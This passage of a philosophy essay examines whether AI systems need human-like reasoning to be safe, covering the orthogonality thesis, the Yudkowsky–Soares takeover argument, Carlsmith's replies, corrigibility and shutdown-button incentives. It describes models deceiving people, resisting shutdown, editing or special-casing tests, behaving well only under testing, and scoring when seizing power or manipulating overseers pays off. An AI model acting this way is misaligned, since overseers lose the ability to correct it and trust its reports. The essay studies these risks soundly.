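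Even complete agreement about moral truths would not guarantee similar behaviour. Realists disagree about whether someone can sincerely believe that an act is wrong and feel no motive to avoid it. If this is possible, a reasoner could know every moral truth and have no motive to act on it.

### Coherent monsters

David Hume argued in 1739 that reason doesn't set our aims. A woman can work out by reasoning that a mushroom is poisonous, but whether she throws it away or uses it to poison her husband depends on what she wants. Hume concluded that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

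Philosophers test this view with imaginary people whose desires are horrible but consistent. Allan Gibbard described a Caligula whose only basic aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. He makes no factual or logical errors, and none of his desires conflict. Street accepts that he would have good reason to torture people, though the rest of us would still have excellent reasons to stop him. She thinks we resist this conclusion partly because we imagine the Roman emperor, who presumably had many ordinary human desires that cruelty would frustrate. A creature with only that one aim would be more like a visitor from another planet than a wicked man.

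Parfit's best-known counterexample, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day, and when Tuesday arrives he minds it as much as anyone would. The man has made no factual or logical mistake, but Parfit thought his preference was plainly irrational, which would mean that reason rules out some aims.

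Street replied that the case depends on its details. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains her point that a man whose preferences change at midnight works against himself, because on Monday he plots to make sure that he will suffer on Tuesday. Humeans can therefore criticise him without saying that reason forbids his aim. But if he also doesn't mind the pain while he is having it, he is consistent, and it is less clear what he has got wrong. The paper argues that these two readings leave out a third.

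The Tuesday case only weakly supports a rule that every reasoner must accept morality. Even if Parfit is right about it, the man's mistake concerns his own suffering. Caligula may avoid that mistake by taking great care over his own future, including Tuesdays.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012) applied Hume's point to machines in *The Superintelligent Will*. He proposed the orthogonality thesis, which says that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any goal. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever. He allowed for exceptions, since a very simple mind couldn't have a goal too complicated for it to represent.

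A standard formula for rational choice shows why this seems plausible. A reasoner picks the action a with the highest expected value, which is

sum over all outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to the outcome, and U(o) is how much the reasoner values that outcome. Better information and clearer thinking improve P but don't change U, so Caligula and a nurse could use the same medical knowledge, one to cause pain and the other to relieve it.

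But real minds may not separate facts from values the way the formula does by design. Critics object that Bostrom gets his conclusion by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If understanding a moral truth were enough to make someone care about it, some goals would be impossible for a mind that understood everything. Bostrom can answer that a mind might lack whatever it takes to be moved by moral truths and still plan better than anyone. He says we can leave open whether the Tuesday man is irrational, as long as we agree that he needn't be unintelligent.

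The thesis also concerns what is possible, so we can infer little from it about what is likely. Language models learn their knowledge and their habits from the same human text, so the two may be closely linked in practice even if they aren't logically linked.

Another objection is that some goals may be too strange to count as goals. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for anything, and that he sees nothing good about having it. She thought we couldn't understand what he meant by wanting it. Davidson similarly argued in *Expressing Evaluations* (1984) that we can't interpret people at all unless we find that they value many of the things we do.

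Bostrom's sand counter tests this view. If it built boats to reach Boracay, guarded the beach and checked its sums, we could explain and predict everything it did by assuming it wanted to count the sand. We might see no point in counting sand, but we would recognise its interest in keeping its boats afloat. Anscombe's question would still have no answer. Whether we understand the machine therefore depends on whether understanding requires seeing some good in what it wants.

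### Understandable and unthinkable

These arguments leave room for a reasoner whom we understand completely but who weighs considerations nothing like ours. For example, two programmers might both know that an honest repair will pass the test half the time and that an edited test will always pass. Both value a pass at 1, so the repair is worth 0.5 to each of them. One counts cheating as a loss of 2, so editing the test is worth 1 − 2 = −1 to her. The other counts it as no loss, so editing is worth 1. They choose differently even though they agree about the code, the probabilities, the arithmetic and which act is cheating.

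In practice, the first programmer might never think of editing the test, just as someone who buys a knife doesn't think of testing it on a neighbour. A buyer who did consider this, and cut bread instead only because it was closer, would meet every criterion in this section. Most people would find him more frightening than someone who talked nonsense, even though we could translate what he said, follow his logic and agree that the bread was closer.

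A Humean would expect such a reasoner to follow some norms out of self-interest, as the simulated bargainers did, but self-interest alone wouldn't protect a neighbour who couldn't fight back.

### Where reflection leads

People sometimes change their values by thinking about them, and a reasoner that starts with norms like ours could do the same. Carlsmith asks whether an AI system's reflection would work like human reflection. He describes philosophy as partly extending familiar ideas to unfamiliar cases. For example, someone who wonders whether it is right to use pigs in medical experiments goes back and forth between her reactions to particular cases and the general principles that might explain them, and revises whichever seems less secure.

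Carlsmith doubts that this process always has a single correct result. If it doesn't, the result depends partly on human habits of thought, such as which reactions a person trusts and how much she values a simple principle. Two reasoners could start with the same idea of honesty and extend it differently to new cases. The same could happen if they started with different ideas that agreed on every case they had met, as "green" and "grue" agree on every emerald examined so far.

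People could disagree in this way about the norm against editing tests, which developed when one person usually wrote a test and others relied on it. Suppose a program writes ten thousand tests for its own use, and one fails. Two people who have followed the norm in every case so far may disagree about whether the program can delete that test. One may say it can because they think the norm protects colleagues, and the other may say it can't because they think the norm protects honesty about whether code works.

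An advanced AI system could probably predict which answer people would reach after long reflection, but Carlsmith worries that its own reasoning might not lead it to that answer. A Kantian or a realist has some reason to expect that it would if it reasoned well, whereas a Humean would say that depends on what it cared about to begin with. Experiments can't settle the matter as they might in engineering, where a bridge built on bad reasoning may collapse. People who reflect carefully also disagree about the moral status of pigs, so an unusual conclusion would not by itself show that the system's way of reflecting was outside the human range.

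## How human-like must an AI system's reasoning be to be safe?

An AI system that reached unusual moral conclusions might still be safe to use. If safety requires human-like reasoning, developers must either make AI systems much more human-like or stop making them more powerful. If it doesn't, developers can concentrate on how the systems behave, and people can benefit from ideas they wouldn't have had themselves.

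### The argument from strange drives

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In a November 2025 essay, Carlsmith reconstructs their central argument in four steps:

1. Current training methods give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour.
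2. What a system with such drives would most want is a world that people would find practically worthless.
3. A superintelligent system could take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. So if anyone builds one with these methods, the future will contain almost nothing that people value.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the first step by comparing training to evolution. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants by giving them a taste for sex and rich food. People later invented birth control and ice cream, which let them satisfy those tastes without leaving more descendants. A system trained to be helpful might likewise acquire drives that lead to helpful behaviour only under familiar conditions.

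The second step depends on how hard the system pursues its drives. If a superintelligence wanted only titanium cubes, it could make more by turning each farm into a factory, so its best plan would leave no farms. It wouldn't have to dislike farms to do this, because they don't count towards its goal.

Carlsmith sees this as a new version of the older argument that an AI system's values must be exactly right because extreme effort magnifies any flaw. He largely accepts that argument for a system that will run the universe as it sees fit, but he doesn't think anyone should build one. In a talk the following month, he added that he wouldn't be happy to give a human that much power either.

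### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith first questions whether an AI's drives will be that strange. Evolution couldn't make people want to spread their genes as such, because nobody had the concept of a gene. But a language model learns what "honest" and "helpful" mean in pretraining, before developers start shaping its behaviour, so its motives can be based on those concepts. Understanding honesty doesn't guarantee that a model will care about it, but it makes honesty easier to train.

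He then notes that models have deceived people and resisted being shut down, but mostly to finish a task, stay helpful, survive or act out a recognisable character. As of late 2025, he knew of no model that had reasoned that it was an alien, that its favourite world would be worthless to humans, and that it should therefore take over. The cheating that researchers recorded in models in 2026 also mostly resembled cheating by people.

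Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from such incidents. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the book's online supplement, they point to chatbots that encouraged users' delusions but, when asked, said that doing so was harmful. They also describe a Claude model that had the human aim of protecting Minecraft players but pursued it in an alien way, by repeatedly walling them into a small box.

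Carlsmith complains that pessimists often count bad behaviour as evidence that AI is hard to make safe but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. A reader of his essay replied that a system that cares only about reward would behave well as long as it couldn't escape control. Good behaviour would then be weak evidence, because we would see it whether or not the system cared only about reward. It supports Carlsmith only to the extent that the theory of strange drives predicted worse behaviour by now.

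His main reply is that even strange drives needn't be fatal, because safety requires an AI system to follow instructions and to reject harmful options, such as seizing power, whenever they arise. A system could do this reliably without having human motives or wanting the same future as we do.

Carlsmith compares an AI system with alien reasoning to an image classifier. Classifiers plainly don't see as people do, since tiny changes to an image can fool them, yet they label most new photographs of cats correctly. Rejecting harmful options may be similar to labelling photographs. Producing the most cat-like image possible is harder, because a search for extremes will find any flaw in the classifier's concept of a cat. Carlsmith thinks that wanting the best possible future is like searching for that image, whereas refusing to seize power is more like labelling photographs.

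He also imagines two AI systems, one motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. For example, the second system might see nothing wrong with a false comment in code. That system would be odd, but it might still refuse to lie to gain power. People's ideas of honesty also differ slightly, and we don't conclude that everyone whose idea differs from ours will betray us.

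### How reliable the refusal has to be

The classifier analogy leaves open how many mistakes we can tolerate. A system that rejected 99.99% of harmful options would still accept about ten out of every 100,000. Carlsmith agrees that the standard must be far higher for a system that could destroy the world than for one that labels cats. He hopes that if a few copies of a system misbehave on odd inputs, the other copies can help deal with those few. That would work only if the copies don't all fail on the same input.

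How strong the refusal must be also depends on how easy it would be to take over. Suppose an AI system values the power it would gain at 10, counts a failed attempt as a loss of 8, and counts the act of seizing power as a loss of 3. If an attempt has an even chance of success, it is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 − 3 = −2

and the system does better by following its instructions, which we can count as 0. If success is certain, the attempt is worth 10 − 3 = 7. Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares assume something close to this second case, in which any wish for more power is enough. He is mainly concerned with less capable systems, whose attempts people could still make difficult.

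Making a system extremely averse to seizing power would cause other problems. Carlsmith suspects that a system with an absolute ban on lying would become so obsessed with avoiding any chance of a lie that it would be of little use. A system that pursues a long-term goal may also find a harmful plan that its aversions don't cover. If it refuses to lie, it may look for a way to take over without lying. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, and it could arise even in a system that understood lying as we do.

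### What happens as systems become more capable

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement also includes *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, which argues that a superintelligence would face extreme cases all the time, because it would have options that nobody has had before. Most of what we eat would likewise seem extreme to our distant ancestors.

Carlsmith answers that developers don't have to make a system more capable and give it dangerous options at the same time. If you had to trust a simulated human brain with an important job, you would get to know it first, and you wouldn't give it an intelligence-enhancing drug on its first day. Developers could similarly train a system to a certain level of ability, test it thoroughly at that level, and only then give it more access. This might not be possible if AI systems improved very quickly or if developers were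 racing each other.

Testing also fails if the system behaves well only to pass the tests. Carlsmith takes this danger seriously and thinks developers would have to rule it out separately. His argument applies only to systems that aren't trying to mislead anyone.

### Accepting correction

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a very intelligent system would be "corrigible", their term for a system that lets people correct it. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, they point out that you would refuse a pill that made you want to murder people, because you care now about the people you would kill. Whatever goals an AI system has, it will usually achieve less of them if somebody changes them or switches the system off.

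*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* describes Yudkowsky and Soares's attempts to design a system with no incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Suppose a system scores points for its work until someone presses a button, and after that only for shutting down cleanly. If it expects 10 points from the work and 6 from shutting down, it gains 4 by keeping people away from the button. The designers might rescale the points so that both are worth 6. But if a setback then cuts the expected value of the work to 3, the system gains 3 by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. Yudkowsky and Soares ran workshops on the problem, but nobody found a good solution.

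Carlsmith thinks this research has concentrated too much on systems that maximise a fixed score. An honest person can refuse to tell a lie today even if that means telling five lies next week, because she is rejecting this lie and isn't trying to minimise the total. A system could accept being switched off in the same way, without adding up what it would lose. He accepts that this conflicts with developers' desire for systems that work hard towards distant goals. Another reader argued that current training rewards results above all, so a rule against resisting shutdown might be only a thin layer over a system built to get around obstacles.

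A safe AI system may have to be less human than we are about being shut down or retrained. People resist being killed or brainwashed, and we don't usually blame them for it. Still, the system wouldn't have to obey every order. Carlsmith describes an AI system that acts as a conscientious objector, which would refuse an order it found abhorrent but wouldn't stop anyone from retraining it or shutting it down.

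Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI system will behave in new circumstances, and he calls the prospect of relying on powerful systems with such motives extremely scary. He wants researchers to use less capable systems to find a way to avoid it.

### Dangerous if human-like, unreadable if not

Some people who work on AI safety see a danger whether or not an AI system works like a human. If a system as capable as a person also works much like one internally, its abilities could grow very fast. Its owners could copy it and run it faster, and if one copy found a productive way of thinking, ten thousand others could have it at once. If the system works differently, people can't understand it by comparing it to themselves, as they partly do with each other, and will struggle to tell what it is trying to do. They can only observe patterns in its behaviour, which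 may not hold in new circumstances.

An AI system can be like us in some ways and not in others. Language models know our norms and usually propose familiar actions, but they add numbers in a way that nobody is taught. We might predict what a model will choose without understanding how it calculates.

People don't always need to understand a mind to rely on it. A mathematician can check a strange proof line by line. Someone who signs a contract with a stranger relies more on the courts and the stranger's reputation than on insight into the stranger's character. Such safeguards may fail against an AI system powerful enough to ignore them, but many systems won't be that powerful.

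Human-likeness is also only weakly linked to how fast an AI system improves. Software can be copied whether or not it thinks like a person, so an unfamiliar system could improve just as fast and also be hard to understand. Rapid progress doesn't make a system unsafe if its motives are good. Still, the dilemma shows that making AI more human would not remove every danger.

### What instructions leave out

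An AI system needs some of the background people share to follow instructions, even if it doesn't need human motives. In a 2018 paper, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared the goals that designers give AI systems to contracts. No contract covers everything that might happen, because the parties can't foresee it all and writing down what they do foresee takes time. Contracts work anyway because laws, customs and shared norms fill the gaps.

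One of their examples is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot may knock it over, since the reward doesn't cover vases. A human worker's contract probably doesn't cover them either, but the worker walks around the vase because everyone understands that the job doesn't include breaking the employer's property.

Suppose a manager writes, "Get the calendar tests passing before tonight's release." The instruction leaves many things open.

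| What comes up | What a programmer would take for granted | What the words alone allow |
|---|---|---|
| The test for February 2024 fails | Add the leap-year rule | Make any change that produces a pass |
| Another team's slow test is holding things up | Ask the team | Delete the test |
| The repair needs a password that a colleague left in a file | Ask the colleague | Use the password |
| No repair is ready by the evening | Tell the manager | Special-case the date and say nothing |

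The manager could add "don't edit or delete tests", but that would still allow special-casing the date and using the password. Each new rule blocks one shortcut, much as an aversion to lying blocks only plans that involve lying. Someone who understands why programmers have tests doesn't need a list of forbidden shortcuts.

Knowing most of the background may not be enough. If a task raises 20 questions that depend on it and a system answers each correctly 95% of the time, it gets all 20 right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99.9% per question, it gets all 20 right about 98% of the time.

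A system doesn't need a human upbringing to learn these things. A contractor from abroad can pick up a new office's customs without growing up with them, and may follow them only to keep the job. Language models are trained on text about most of our customs, but the experiments on cheating showed that they don't always act on what they have learned.

### Two ways to make AI more human

Researchers who want AI systems to care about norms have looked for ways to copy more of human psychology. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers a future AI system that learns much as the human brain does. He assumes it would pursue reward ruthlessly by default, and asks what its designers should reward.

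Byrnes suggests adapting two human drives for AI systems. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that people we admire approve of us, and it gradually develops into pride in being honest or helpful. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's pain or pick fights.

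A powerful AI system motivated only by sympathy might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin to make them feel good. Byrnes hopes that pride in respecting people's wishes would prevent this, but he sees several ways the plan could fail. The system might care as little about people as we do about bacteria, or devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears. It might also be honest only when it could get caught. Byrnes admits that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence might have no reason to imagine this.

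He goes back and forth on this last worry. People can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom will catch them in a lie, so pride doesn't always depend on a real audience. But people with unchecked power often behave badly. He doesn't expect the world he describes to turn out well and is looking for the least hopeless plan.

Another approach copies the steps of human moral reasoning but not human drives. In 2022, Zhijing Jin, Sydney Levine and colleagues tested language models on cases where people might accept breaking a rule, such as cutting into a queue. They prompted a model to consider the rule's purpose and who would be better or worse off if someone broke it. This improved its predictions of people's judgements. The same questions could help a system decide whether it may delete a test that only it uses.

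This approach is easier to try because it works with existing models and leaves a record that people can read. But a system that predicts people would object to an act has no reason to avoid it unless it cares whether they object. Byrnes's plan addresses that problem directly, though it depends on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet and on his own theory of how human social drives work. Both approaches may also copy human faults. Volkswagen's engineers had social drives and could reason about rules, but they still designed software to cheat emissions tests.

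### Building systems that think differently

The sociologist James Evans wants some AI systems to be less like humans. Scientists with similar training who read the same papers tend to think of the same ideas, so a machine that imitates them will mostly suggest what they would soon have found anyway. A group usually solves problems better when its members make different mistakes, and Evans argues that an unfamiliar kind of intelligence could add to that variety.

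In a 2023 paper, Jamshid Sourati and Evans built a network that linked materials, properties and the scientists who had written about them. If many scientists know about both a material and a property, someone will probably soon connect the two. Predictions of future discoveries were up to 400% more precise when they were based partly on what each scientist knew than when they were based on the content of papers alone. Sourati and Evans then searched for promising combinations that few scientists were in a position to notice, in order to find ideas that people would otherwise reach much later or not at all.

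This needn't conflict with what Byrnes wants, because a system that suggests ideas doesn't need as much human-like judgement as one that acts on them. If Evans's program proposes an unlikely material for a battery, a chemist can make a small sample and test it, using background knowledge that the program lacks, such as where it is safe to run the test. If the program ordered the ingredients and ran the experiments itself, it would need that knowledge too.
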